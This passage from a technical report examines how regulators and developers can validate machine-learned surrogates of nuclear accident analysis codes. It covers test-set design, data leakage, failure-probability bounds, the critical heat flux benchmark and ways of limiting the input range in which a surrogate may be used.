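Other clauses are written for codes that solve physical equations. ONR expects a derivation of those equations, checks inside the code that mass and energy are conserved throughout the calculation, and proof that dividing the problem into finer cells would not change the answer. A surrogate's developer can offer substitutes for some of this, such as mass and energy balances at the surrogate's boundary in place of the internal checks. The developer can also add training runs until the error stops falling, but this is weaker than a convergence test because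 the error may level off while still large if the network is too simple or lacks an important input.

ONR also wants sensitivity analyses to demonstrate that there are no cliff-edge effects. If a surrogate has smoothed over a jump in the original code's results, a sensitivity analysis on the surrogate will not show it. The demonstration therefore needs runs of the original code, with extra runs wherever the ranking of phenomena or a classifier suggests a boundary.

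The clause on comparing calculation methods is the hardest to apply to surrogates. The second method should have an independent origin and differ in its numerical methods or its physics, because agreement between a method and one derived from it may reveal little. A surrogate is derived from the original code, so close agreement between them gives no independent support for the physics. ONR defines validation as comparison with data from experiments "or other trusted sources", so a licensee could still try to use the comparison by arguing that a well-validated code is a trusted source for its surrogate. The argument seems sound within the range where experiments support the code, but the guide does not settle whether it is acceptable.

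ONR's statement that codes should not be treated as "black boxes" comes from a passage on the competence of users, where the example is checking whether a shorter time step changes the result. It requires analysts to understand the tools they use. Critics of neural networks might also cite the statement, but it does not cover how far a reviewer can demand an explanation of a network's outputs.

### What the US gap assessment found

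In June 2023 the NRC began to examine whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, according to the NRC's page on the subject. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, began with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, the institute checked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the result. The institute then searched the regulations for conflicts.

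The contractor found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides assume that a person does the work. Most of the categories are unrelated to accident calculations, so the count of 71 is a poor measure of the obstacles to surrogates.

The relevant category is "special computations", which covers calculations that AI could support, especially where there is a database to learn from. The contractor judged the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating such calculations. It found the regulations more flexible, because they seldom prescribe how to carry out a computation. The exceptions are emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking), for which the regulations call for physics-based models with particular attributes.

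The exception for emergency core cooling covers the best-known use of safety analysis codes, the calculation of peak cladding temperature after a pipe break. It affects the two options in the US regulation differently. The pessimistic option, set out in Appendix K, prescribes some of the formulas, such as the Baker-Just equation for the reaction between hot cladding and steam. A surrogate trained on a code that solves this equation would approximate its effects without solving it, and the NRC has not said whether that would comply. The best-estimate option is more flexible, and in its guide to such calculations the NRC commits to considering other models and methods if the applicant supports them properly.

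In November 2026 the NRC's page still described the framework as "generally sufficient". This is compatible with the contractor's complaint about special computations. Most of the rules do not forbid a surrogate, but neither the applicant nor the reviewer can look up how much evidence is enough.

The contractor recommended new guides on issues common to many uses of AI: data quality, systematic testing that includes rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations. It also suggested studying other agencies' work and running a pilot program. In an NRC memo, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop*, Lamb notes that such a pilot could help evaluate AI-enabled computation in licensed activities. A pilot of that kind would be closer to the case of a surrogate in a safety analysis code than any of the exercises that followed.

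### US guidance since the assessment

An NRC working group took up the recommendations. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented its conclusions in September of that year. The group had compared nine options:

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A technical report in the NRC's NUREG series | Revising the existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Relying on consensus standards for AI |
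| Interim staff guidance | Leaving regulations and guidance unchanged |
| A desk guide for staff | Starting a new rulemaking |
| A universal regulatory guide for AI | |

The group recommended that each subject area use the kind of document that suits it, rather than choosing one of the five preferred options for the whole agency. It recommended starting with topics where AI will affect regulated activities, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. Its examples did not include accident calculations. Dennis acknowledged that, in the meantime, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete. He reported that early meetings and draft reports had helped, so they are worth considering for anyone who wants to submit a surrogate.

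*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the most concrete product so far, a practice review. Argonne National Laboratory wrote a mock safety submission, and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. The AI application monitored a system that purifies liquid sodium. It compared sensor readings with a calibrated physics-based model and calculated the likelihood of various faults.

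The reviewers asked how the developers had divided their data between training, tuning and testing, and how accuracy varied with each input. They also asked how the developers had verified the physics-based components, how they would check the uncertainty estimates, and how they would decide when to recalibrate. All of these questions apply directly to a surrogate. The question about each input is particularly useful, because good average accuracy can hide a region, such as very small breaks, where the surrogate fails. Vilim and colleagues also conclude that the required accuracy should depend on how the AI affects the safety of the system, but they leave the method for deriving it to future work. For a surrogate, this would mean deriving the required accuracy from the margin to the safety limit.

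They expected to publish the report in early 2026, but the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows that it was still a draft when they presented it at a symposium that March. In February 2026 the NRC published a report on matching scrutiny to risk, again for monitoring the condition of equipment. According to NRC slides from May 2026, the method in that report accounts for the component's importance to safety, the function of the monitoring, the consequences of failure and the maturity of the technology. The slides also mention a framework, then still in development, for evaluating machine learning in condition monitoring.

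By late 2026 this work had not led to a guide for surrogates in accident analysis. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, as of October, lists a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan among the agency's accomplishments, but no guide for applicants. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that a new strategy was due within months and quotes the NRC's chief AI officer as saying that the agency must evaluate "where regulatory approaches may need to evolve". Finding later guidance may require searching for "super intelligence" as well as AI, because the NRC is adopting that term, as a change of name only, under an executive order of September 29, 2026.

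International standards do not yet cover the validation of machine-learned surrogates in safety analysis codes. A document from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) proposes a series of nuclear AI standards, but the committee responsible deals with instrumentation, control and electrical systems, so the series would not address accident calculations.

### The joint paper by three regulators

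The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is the clearest account of their concerns about AI. A disclaimer states that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, so an applicant cannot claim compliance with it and a reviewer cannot reject a submission for departing from it.

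The regulators classify AI systems by how significant a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. A surrogate in a licensing calculation falls in the group where a failure could significantly affect safety but people can verify the output before acting on it. The regulators want a robust verification process for this group, because an unnoticed error could still do harm. A surrogate is easier to verify than most AI systems because the analyst can run the original code on any input and compare the answers.

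The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC favor dividing an AI system into modules with well-defined functions, so that developers can isolate errors and trace their causes. This preference supports replacing one part of a code instead of all of it. But the modules in an accident code depend on each other, so the ASSAS partners could have made the errors worse if they had split coolant flow from core degradation.

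The paper also recommends clear system boundaries, with conventional software limiting what enters and leaves the AI component. The regulators suggest that trust might then rest on the surrounding architecture, provided every output within the limits is safe. A surrogate rarely meets that condition. Output limits will stop a negative mass of water or a cladding temperature of 5,000 °C. But if the surrogate predicts 1,150 °C where the original code would give 1,230 °C (illustrative figures), they will not catch the error, even though it moves the result from above the US limit for cladding temperature to below it.

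Most discouragingly, they say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They add that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. They were referring to systems that have a huge number of internal states and, in some cases, keep learning in service.

A surrogate can avoid part of this problem if its developer stops training it before the tests and the original code remains available. Suppose the developer defines failure as a surrogate error of more than 20 °C in peak cladding temperature, draws n inputs at random from the distribution that the safety analysis will use, and runs both the surrogate and the code on each. If the surrogate never fails, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure probability p satisfies

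p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. With 59 runs the bound is about 5 percent, by the same arithmetic as the Wilks formula. A bound of 1 percent takes 299 runs and a bound of 0.1 percent takes 2,995. At five hours per run on 59 processors, these would take 30 hours and about 11 days (the tolerance and the computing figures are illustrative). The 1,100 test accidents of Jeong and colleagues already support an estimate of this kind. If they were a random sample, the observed failure rate of 3.2 percent implies a true rate of roughly 2 to 4 percent by the flat-line standard.

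The bound holds only for inputs from the distribution that the developer sampled, and a type of accident that makes up one in 10,000 of those inputs will probably not appear in 2,995 runs. For a surrogate that steps through time, each test must simulate a complete accident in the coupled code. The bound also excludes code error. So the regulators' statement is too pessimistic for a fixed surrogate within a well-defined set of inputs, but it is a fair warning about any use outside that set.

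Analysts can also check the surrogate during the safety analysis itself by rerunning the original code. They can use the surrogate to find the most severe cases and then report the temperatures from the original code. This corrects the surrogate's errors in those cases but cannot reveal a severe case that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be mild, so analysts should also rerun a random sample of the cases that appear mild. The original code is too slow to check a training simulator's surrogate during a session, so all the evidence for that surrogate must be gathered beforehand.

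### Requirements, evidence and open points

The table covers the points on which a surrogate most needs its own evidence. The last row contains the joint paper's concern, which is not a requirement.

| Requirement or concern | Evidence that would meet it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.203: test the model against experimental or plant data | Experiments for the original code, plus unseen code runs for the surrogate | Whether the NRC accepts evidence in two layers |
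| IAEA Requirement 18: verify the method | Matching outputs from the trained and the installed surrogate | What else verification means without physical equations |
| ONR: state the limits of application | A tested range of inputs and a means of preventing use outside it | How to set limits when many inputs vary together |
| ONR: keep tuning data out of validation | Test runs that played no part in training or in choosing the network | How much the test accidents must differ from the training accidents |
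| ONR: check conservation throughout the calculation | Mass and energy balances over complete accidents | How large an imbalance is acceptable |
| US emergency core cooling rules: use a physics-based model | The original code's results for the limiting cases | Whether a surrogate's own result can ever count |
| Joint paper: no method to quantify failure probability | Random complete runs of the surrogate and the original code | The error that counts as failure, and the acceptable failure rate |

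## Designing training and test runs that can expose errors

Test runs that are kept out of training, as ONR's tuning clause requires, can still be too easy. If they cover only mild accidents or closely resemble the training runs, a surrogate can pass without anyone learning how it behaves near the safety limit. Training runs should cover the inputs as thoroughly as the computing budget allows. Test runs should show the error the surrogate will make in the safety analysis, so the inputs for at least some of them have to be drawn independently and at random from that analysis's input distribution.

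### Ways of choosing the runs

In random sampling, the developer draws the inputs of each run from their probability distributions, independently of earlier runs. Semenova (2025) points out in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* that such points can cluster and leave large gaps. A regular grid avoids these gaps but needs far too many runs when there are more than a few inputs. Random draws are still the right basis for a test set, because the 95 percent bound on a surrogate's failure probability depends on them.

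Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs more evenly than simple random sampling. For N runs, the developer divides each input's distribution into N intervals of equal probability, draws one value from each interval, and combines the values across inputs at random. With 50 runs, exactly one falls in the top 2 percent of break sizes and one in the top 2 percent of pump delays.

Latin hypercube sampling guarantees coverage of each input separately but does little to ensure coverage of combinations. Suppose the dangerous accidents are those in the top 14 percent of both break size and pump delay, a region with about 2 percent of the probability. Fifty random runs have a 37 percent chance of missing this region entirely, and fifty Latin hypercube runs still have a 32 percent chance.

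A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which later points fall into the gaps between earlier ones. It usually covers combinations of a few inputs better than a Latin hypercube, and the developer can add points without starting again. But its points are not independent, so the failure bound does not strictly apply to test runs taken from it.

In adaptive sampling, the developer runs an initial batch, fits a surrogate, and uses it to decide where to run the code next. For a Gaussian process with prediction m(x) and standard deviation s(x), a common rule picks the input with the smallest value of

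U(x) = |m(x) − T| / s(x)

where T is the safety limit. Take a limit of 1,204 °C and two candidate inputs (illustrative figures). The surrogate predicts 1,190 °C with a standard deviation of 7 °C for one, so U is 2. It predicts 1,100 °C with a standard deviation of 80 °C for the other, so U is 1.3, and the developer runs that one first because the surrogate is less sure which side of the limit it lies on.

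This puts the runs where they affect the safety decision most. Research on models of electricity grids supports this approach. *Data Generation for Stability Studies of Power Systems* (2025) cites evidence that good data near the stability boundary matter more for accuracy than anything else. But the rule relies on the surrogate's estimate of its own error. If a smooth surrogate has missed a cliff edge and gives a small standard deviation there, U stays large and the developer never runs the code there. The developer should therefore choose some of the training runs without using the surrogate. Adaptive runs are also a poor sample for estimating the average error, because they come mostly from the hardest inputs.

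Semenova reviewed 20 recent surrogate studies from various fields and found that they often used basic or ad hoc sampling instead of an adaptive method.

### The ASSAS database

The training database for the ASSAS simulator is a large example of such a design. ASSAS describes it as more than 1,000 accident scenarios and 70 terabytes of ASTEC output, with about a dozen possible operator actions sampled at random. Stakhanova and Dressner (2025), in *ASSAS*, specify ten varied quantities, most of them the times of operator actions, sampled with Sobol sequences. The accidents are a total loss of electrical power and a medium-sized pipe break, which replaced the large break first planned.

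Each quantity has a range. In the loss-of-power accident, for example, the operators can change the mode of the pressurizer's relief valve at any time in the first 25,000 seconds and start pumping water into the reactor's coolant circuit at any time in the first 35,000 seconds. The developers also constrained the order of events, so the pumps can start only after the valve mode changes. A list of minimum and maximum values therefore overstates what the database covers. If a trainee starts the pumps first, both times may be within range, but no training run contains that order.

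The plan was to run 1,000 samples for each of the two accidents, but in November 2025 the database held 1,102 sets of results in total, of which 1,045 were ready for use. Of the 1,102 sets, 436 belonged to the two main series for the loss of power and 220 to the series for the pipe break. Another 368 had names that mark them as tests, and the remaining 78 had names that refer to the inputs and outputs of the CESAR module.

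The 70 terabytes are an even poorer measure of coverage. ASTEC's output covers up to three days of an accident in steps of at most 10 seconds, so a three-day run contains at least 26,000 states. A thousand such runs would supply 26 million examples for a surrogate that predicts each state from the previous one, but they would represent only a thousand accidents. *The KIT Computational and Experimental Framework on Severe Accident Research* (Gabrielli, 2026) describes a vessel surrogate with 130 million adjustable parameters and 880 training scenarios.

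According to CORDIS, the project will open the database to other researchers. A reviewer could then choose test accidents without the developer's involvement, provided the developer has recorded which accidents were used in training.

### How a test set misses a small region

By the same arithmetic as the failure bound, if a region holds a share p of the input probability, n random runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.02, a 95 percent chance of at least one run in the region takes 149 runs. A developer who sets aside 10 percent of 1,000 runs for testing has only 100, and there is a 13 percent chance that all of them miss the region.

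A single run that lands in the region shows that the region exists but gives little information about the error there. It takes nearly 800 random runs to have a 95 percent chance of at least ten hits. Such a region need not involve an extreme value of any single input. If an accident becomes severe when each of three independent inputs lies in its worst quarter, the severe cases make up 1/64 of the probability, or 1.6 percent.

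Small test sets are common where data are expensive. *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) reports a test on only 29 measurements from ring-shaped channels, a number kept small so that most of the scarce data could go into training. The developers checked that the 29 points were spread across the range of the training data, because a test set clustered in one part of that range would give a misleading score. The check is worth copying, but 29 randomly chosen points would still miss a region containing 2 percent of the data more than half the time.

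When the developer already suspects where the trouble lies, the remedy is to sample that region separately and weight the results. Suppose 100 random runs outside the region produce one failure and 100 inside it produce ten (illustrative figures). The overall failure rate is then

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0118

or about 1.2 percent. Pooling all 200 runs would give 5.5 percent, which is far too high for the whole distribution, and quoting only the weighted figure would hide the 10 percent failure rate where the accident is worst. A report should contain the rate inside the region as well as the weighted one.

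### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases enters a model during development and inflates its test score. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study errors in machine-learning research, compiled a list of its forms, which *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) reproduces. The list includes duplicates, training and test samples that depend on each other, and the use of test data when processing or selecting variables.

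Random test splits are especially misleading for surrogates that step through time. Suppose the cladding heats up by 0.5 K per second and the code saves a state every 10 seconds (illustrative figures). If the developer shuffles all the states and holds out 10 percent for testing, about 99 percent of the test states have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. A model that copied the neighbor's temperature would be off by only 5 K and look excellent, but it could not predict a new accident, which has no neighboring states in the training set.

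The network that Dressner and colleagues trained on early ASSAS data predicted each state from the previous four, using a window that moved forward one state at a time. Two successive windows therefore share three of their four inputs, and the correct answer for one is an input to the next. Randomly splitting the windows into training and test sets would put many of the test answers into the training inputs.

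The developer has to assign each whole accident to training, tuning or testing before cutting it into windows. Near-duplicate runs, such as Stakhanova and colleagues' ASTEC runs that differed only by a tiny change in one mass, should all go into the same set. Averages and ranges for scaling the data should come from the training runs alone. If the developer examines failed test runs and adds training runs near them, the old test set has influenced development, so the final score has to come from a new test set.

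Two studies from other fields tried to isolate the effect. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes tests of a model that predicts solar cell performance. With the test cells and the size of the training set fixed, adding other cells from the same publication lowered the mean error by 0.215 percent, and adding cells from the same institution lowered it by 0.106 percent. When duplicates were also allowed in the training set, the error fell by 0.601 percent. The model's inputs did not include the name of the publication or institution, so it must have learned patterns specific to them from the rest of the data.

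*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2025 study of fault diagnosis in bearings, kept the trained model fixed, changed only the test set, and again found that leakage made the results too optimistic. A surrogate's developer can do the same by testing one trained network on both unused states from the training accidents and whole unseen accidents. If the error is much larger for the unseen accidents, only that error is relevant to the safety analysis.

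How much the test accidents must differ from the training accidents depends on the intended use. Holding out whole accidents at random is enough if the analysis will cover the same kinds of accident with different timings. If the surrogate must handle a break in a pipe it wasn't trained on, the developer has to hold out every accident with a break in one particular pipe, train on the rest, and measure the surrogate's error on the held-out accidents.

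### Runs that crash

Some runs of the original code stop early because the solver does not converge, as in the CTF tests by Furlong and colleagues. Deleting these runs is harmless only if they are scattered at random. In severe accident simulations, they may well cluster where conditions change fastest, for example when water floods very hot fuel or part of the core collapses. Deleting them would then remove the worst accidents from both the training and test data.

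Suppose a developer plans 200 random test runs, ten crash, and the surrogate passes the other 190. The failure rate across all 200 runs is zero if the surrogate would have passed the ten crashed runs and 5 percent if it would have failed them all. The developer should report both figures, because the completed runs don't show how the surrogate would have performed on the crashed ones.

By logging the inputs and stopping time of every crashed run, the developer can check whether the crashes cluster. The developer can then repeat the crashed runs with shorter time steps, and repeat a few completed runs with the same shorter steps to check that the results don't change. If the runs still crash, their inputs should stay outside the permitted range. The histories up to the crash are still usable for testing, though they may end before the temperature peaks.

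A database's own labels may not identify these runs. On the ASSAS data hub, "invalid" means that the software cannot read a file, and the other labels also describe stages of file conversion. The difference between 1,102 sets and 1,045 valid ones therefore does not measure how often ASTEC crashed.

### What an average score hides

The usual summary of a surrogate's accuracy is the predictivity coefficient

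Q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the original code's output in test run i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's output for the same input, and ȳ is the average of the code's outputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and a flat line at the average scores 0. The runs that Jeong and colleagues counted as failures under their flat-line standard were those with a score below 0.

In a hypothetical set of 200 test runs, 12 lie near the safety limit, the code's peak cladding temperatures have a standard deviation of 100 K, and every surrogate error is 10 K. The squared errors add up to 200 × 10² = 20,000 and the squared deviations to 200 × 100² = 2,000,000, so Q² is 1 − 20,000/2,000,000 = 0.99. If the error in one of the 12 runs near the limit is instead 80 K, the squared errors add up to 199 × 10² + 80² = 26,300, and Q² falls only to about 0.987.

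| Measure (illustrative) | All errors 10 K | One error of 80 K |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Root-mean-square error, all 200 runs | 10 K | 11.5 K |
| Root-mean-square error, 12 runs near the limit | 10 K | 25 K |
| Largest error | 10 K | 80 K |

An error of 80 K near the limit can hide a breach of it, yet the first two measures barely react.

Q² also depends on which runs the developer chose to test. Errors of 10 K give a Q² of 0.75 if the standard deviation of the outputs is 20 K, and 0.999 if it is 300 K. Adding very mild and very severe accidents to the test set therefore raises the score without making the surrogate more accurate. Calculating Q² over all the time steps of a heat-up has a similar effect, because the temperature varies by hundreds of kelvin within each run.

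A developer should therefore report the largest error and the error near the safety limit alongside Q². The largest error should be given with its sign, because underpredicting cladding temperature is more dangerous than overpredicting it, and with the number of test runs, because a larger test set is more likely to contain a bad case. The error near the limit should cover every run in which either the code or the surrogate comes within, say, 50 K of the limit. Selecting runs by the surrogate's output alone would leave out severe accidents that it wrongly predicts to be mild. The developer should also report separately how many runs are above the limit in the code but below it in the surrogate. None of these figures is a prediction interval, which requires further steps.

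A single trained network may also score well by chance. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) trained its networks 20 times from scratch and reported the average score with a 95 percent confidence interval. This shows whether a design works reliably, but the particular network that goes into the code still needs its own test.

### The OECD/NEA critical heat flux benchmark

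The critical heat flux benchmark of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) combined several kinds of test. Its models are trained on experimental data, so they are not surrogates, but most of the benchmark's methods also apply to surrogates. According to *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (2025), many earlier studies had worked separately with limited or proprietary data, and the field needed a common benchmark.

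Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) set out the rules for the first phase in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*. Participants could train on the same NRC collection that Furlong and colleagues used, which contains measurements in evenly heated vertical tubes from 59 sources over 60 years. The organizers then asked for predictions on a blind set whose measured values only they knew. A third test consisted of ten "slices". Each slice varies one input in 15 steps and holds the others constant, so that anyone can see whether the predicted trend makes physical sense.

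The organizers also closed a route for leakage. A heat balance for a tube of diameter D and heated length L gives the heat flux as

q = G·D·(h_out − h_in) / (4L)

where G is the mass flux, meaning the mass of water that flows through each square meter per second, and h is the energy content of a kilogram of water at the outlet or inlet. The outlet value follows from the pressure and the quality, which is roughly the steam's share of the flow by mass. A model that receives the quality, the inlet temperature and the tube's dimensions can therefore calculate the answer without learning anything about boiling. For the first three measurements in the database, this formula reproduces the critical heat flux to within about 2 percent. The organizers withheld the inlet temperature from the blind set for this reason.

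Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) presented the results in slides under the same title. The slides list 47 entries from 30 institutions in one place and 48 from 31 in another. The reference was the 2006 look-up table, which engineers have long used for this purpose. It lists the critical heat flux by pressure, mass flux and quality for an 8 mm tube, and a correction factor adjusts the value for other diameters.

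| Data | Points | Largest reduction in error compared with the look-up table |
|---|---|---|
| Public database, including training data | 24,579 | 3 to 5 times |
| Blind set, within the database's range | about 310 | 2 to 3 times |
| Blind set, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | 2 times |
| Blind set, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | No comparison possible |

The figures are for the best entries. The gain was smaller on the blind data within the range than on the public database, as expected, since most of the public data had been used for training. Models based on decision trees, which divide the inputs into boxes and assign a value to each, generally did better than neural networks. Most models performed well on the blind points within the range, but the Q² score still got worse. Le Corre and colleagues attribute this to the different range of the data, which is the weakness of Q² described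 above.

In the slices, the organizers saw no obvious overfitting for most models, but some models gave strange constant outputs as length, pressure or mass flux changed. The predictions also differed widely where measurements were missing, even inside the overall range of the database. The slides do not link these odd trends to the individual models' average errors, so it is unclear whether any of the best-scoring entries were affected.

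The specification does contain a clear case, a neural network that the organizers included as an example. Over the whole database its root-mean-square error was 12.6 percent, compared with about 36 percent for the look-up table. (The specification prints the table's mean and root-mean-square errors as 36.3 and 19.8 percent, which must be the wrong way round because the root-mean-square error can never be the smaller.) In the first slice, only the tube's diameter changes:

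| Diameter (mm) | Look-up table (kW/m²) | Example network (kW/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,258 | 658 |
| 5 | 796 | 305 |
| 8 | 629 | 450 |
| 10 | 563 | 449 |
| 11 | 537 | 377 |
| 15 | 459 | 484 |
| 16 | 445 | 439 |

The network's prediction halves, recovers, drops by 16 percent between 10 and 11 mm, and rises again, with no evident physical reason for these swings. The network's low average error did not reveal them. The look-up table's smooth decline comes from a simple correction factor, so it is not the truth either.

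A random test set can also share a flaw with the training data. In the database, the critical heat flux correlates with the heated length of the tube, and nearly all the entrants used length as an input. According to the specification, no physical mechanism justifies this dependence in long tubes. Measurements held out from the same database contain the same correlation, so a model that relies on it can still score well. Holding out whole sources is a stricter test, but it is awkward here because one source supplied 5,252 measurements and another supplied only one.

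The benchmark's organizers could compare each slice with only the few experiments near it. A surrogate's developer can instead run the original code to get the correct answer at every point. Ten slices of 15 points each take 150 runs. Slices are most useful where they cross the safety limit or a suspected cliff edge.

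## Setting the range of inputs in which the surrogate may be used

A good test score applies only to inputs like those in the test runs. The developer therefore has to state the range of those inputs, and the code has to enforce it during each run. The training domain is the region of inputs that the training runs cover. The permitted range is the region in which the developer has tested the surrogate and allows its use. This range should normally lie inside the training domain, because use outside that domain is extrapolation.

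The permitted input range may have to be smaller than the range covered by the training data, because a surrogate can be inaccurate even where it has training data. Kaizer (2015) notes that engineers commonly assume a critical heat flux model predicts equally well everywhere they apply it, and that the usual assessments can miss subregions where it does worse.

### A minimum and a maximum for each input

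The simplest permitted range is a box formed by a lower and an upper limit for each input, usually the smallest and largest values in the training runs. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, found that the vast majority of earlier publications used boxes. They consider this practical if the runs fill the box densely, but some simulations fail, which leaves regions of the box without data.

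A box also ignores relations between inputs. When water and steam are in equilibrium, the pressure fixes their temperature, at 180 °C for 1 MPa, 212 °C for 2 MPa and 342 °C for 15 MPa. If the training runs contain only such mixtures, at pressures from 1 to 15 MPa, an input of 2 MPa and 320 °C is within both limits. But it describes steam 108 °C above the boiling point, which no training run contained. Steam like this appears when the water level falls below the top of the fuel, so the box would allow the surrogate to be used outside its training data as the accident became serious.

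The Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlation, can detect such a point. For two inputs with correlation ρ, each measured in standard deviations from its average (z₁ and z₂), it is

D = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

For example, if ρ = 0.95, a point two standard deviations above average in both inputs has D = 2.0. If one input is instead two standard deviations below average, D is 12.6, although neither input is more unusual on its own.

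With many inputs, most of the box can be far from the data even if the inputs are uncorrelated. The largest ball that fits inside a box with equal sides fills 79 percent of it in two dimensions, 52 percent in three and 16 percent in five. In ten dimensions the share is

π⁵ / (120 × 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.0025

or about 0.25 percent. If each input runs from −1 to 1, the ball's surface is at a distance of 1 from the center, while a typical random point in the box is at about 1.8. Developers often draw inputs from bell-shaped distributions, so most of their runs cluster around the center and a few extreme runs set the limits. Nearly all of the box may then be far from that cluster. Spreading the runs evenly helps less than one might expect, because 1,000 runs with ten inputs are about as many as a grid with only two values of each input.

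In *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to correct a coarse climate model, and switched the correction off in any column of air that a check classed as unfamiliar. Without a check, the run crashed after 38 days. With a box around the training data as the check, the run completed the year, but its temperature error was 5.15 K, compared with 2.09 K for the climate model without the network. With a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a curved boundary around the training data, the error fell to 1.58 K. The box had rejected 36 percent of the columns and the classifier rejected 40 percent, so the improvement came mainly from rejecting different columns.

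### Convex hull, distance, density and variance

Each alternative to the box makes mistakes of its own:

| Permitted range | Inputs it wrongly accepts | Inputs it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for each input | Combinations that never occurred in training | Values just past a limit that hardly affect the output |
| Convex hull | Holes and gaps between groups of runs | Almost every new input when there are very many inputs |
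| Distance to the nearest training runs | Points near a run but across a cliff edge | Isolated points where the output varies smoothly |
| Estimated data density | Well-sampled regions where the surrogate fits badly | Rare accidents that the surrogate predicts well |
| Threshold on predicted variance | Regions where the surrogate is confidently wrong | Accurate predictions with an overestimated variance |

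The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains every training run. A point x lies inside it if some weighted average of the runs, with no negative weights, equals x. The hull excludes the superheated steam in the example above, provided the curve relating pressure and temperature is close enough to straight. But it also includes any holes in the data, such as a region where the original code crashed. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore treat being inside the hull as necessary for a valid prediction but not sufficient. They first search the training data for holes and separate clusters. If they find any, they use a one-class support vector machine to set the valid range. Otherwise, they use the hull.

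Even the necessary condition is too strict when there are very many inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 inputs, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the geometric reason, that in many dimensions most of the volume lies near the boundary. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) reports that predictions from models of forces between atoms fall almost exclusively outside the hull, and proposes data density as a better guide to where these models are accurate. For a surrogate that takes a whole temperature field as input, a hull test would probably reject every input. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull as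 one remedy, but notes that using the hull takes a lot of computation when there are many data points.

A distance limit accepts an input if it is close enough to one or more training runs. The result depends on how the developer scales the inputs, because a difference of 10 K has no natural equivalent in pascals. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes this objection and argues for estimated density instead, which accounts for how many runs are nearby. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) provides some evidence for density, describing a density measure that correlates with both actual errors and the disagreement among several models trained on different subsets of the data.

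A limit based on the density of the training data has two drawbacks in accident analysis. If the developer draws the training runs from realistic input distributions, few of them will be severe accidents, so the limit may reject the cases that matter most. A slow accident also leaves thousands of nearly identical states in the data, which make a region look dense even if only one accident passed through it. The developer should therefore count the accidents near a point instead of the states.

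*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* tested these definitions on models that predict chemical properties and found none clearly best. The hull and density methods rejected the most test compounds, which limited the models' use. Distance methods rejected fewer, but with some distance measures the accepted predictions were less accurate.

A variance threshold uses the surrogate's estimate of its uncertainty. *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026) describes a simulation that queries six Gaussian processes at each point of a surface and compares the highest variance with a fixed threshold. The simulation uses the surrogates' predictions if the variance is below the threshold, and otherwise calls the original solver and retrains the surrogates on the result. Retraining during a run is unsuitable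 for a safety calculation, because the developer has not tested the retrained surrogate. The developer can instead save the rejected inputs, add them to the training data later and test the new surrogate from the beginning.

For a surrogate with about ten inputs, a reasonable choice is a quick first check with a box, followed by a distance limit or a one-class classifier. The developer can set the distance limit by plotting the surrogate error against the distance for a set of test runs and finding where the largest errors start to exceed the tolerance. The developer then has to confirm the limit with a second set of test runs.

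### Tube-trained networks in rod bundles

These definitions all cover only the inputs that the developer listed. Two 2026 studies of critical heat flux show what can happen when something outside that list changes. Furlong and colleagues had already put networks trained on tube data into CTF, but had used them only to simulate tubes. In a reactor's rod bundle, water also flows sideways between neighboring channels, and the grids that hold the rods in place disturb the flow.

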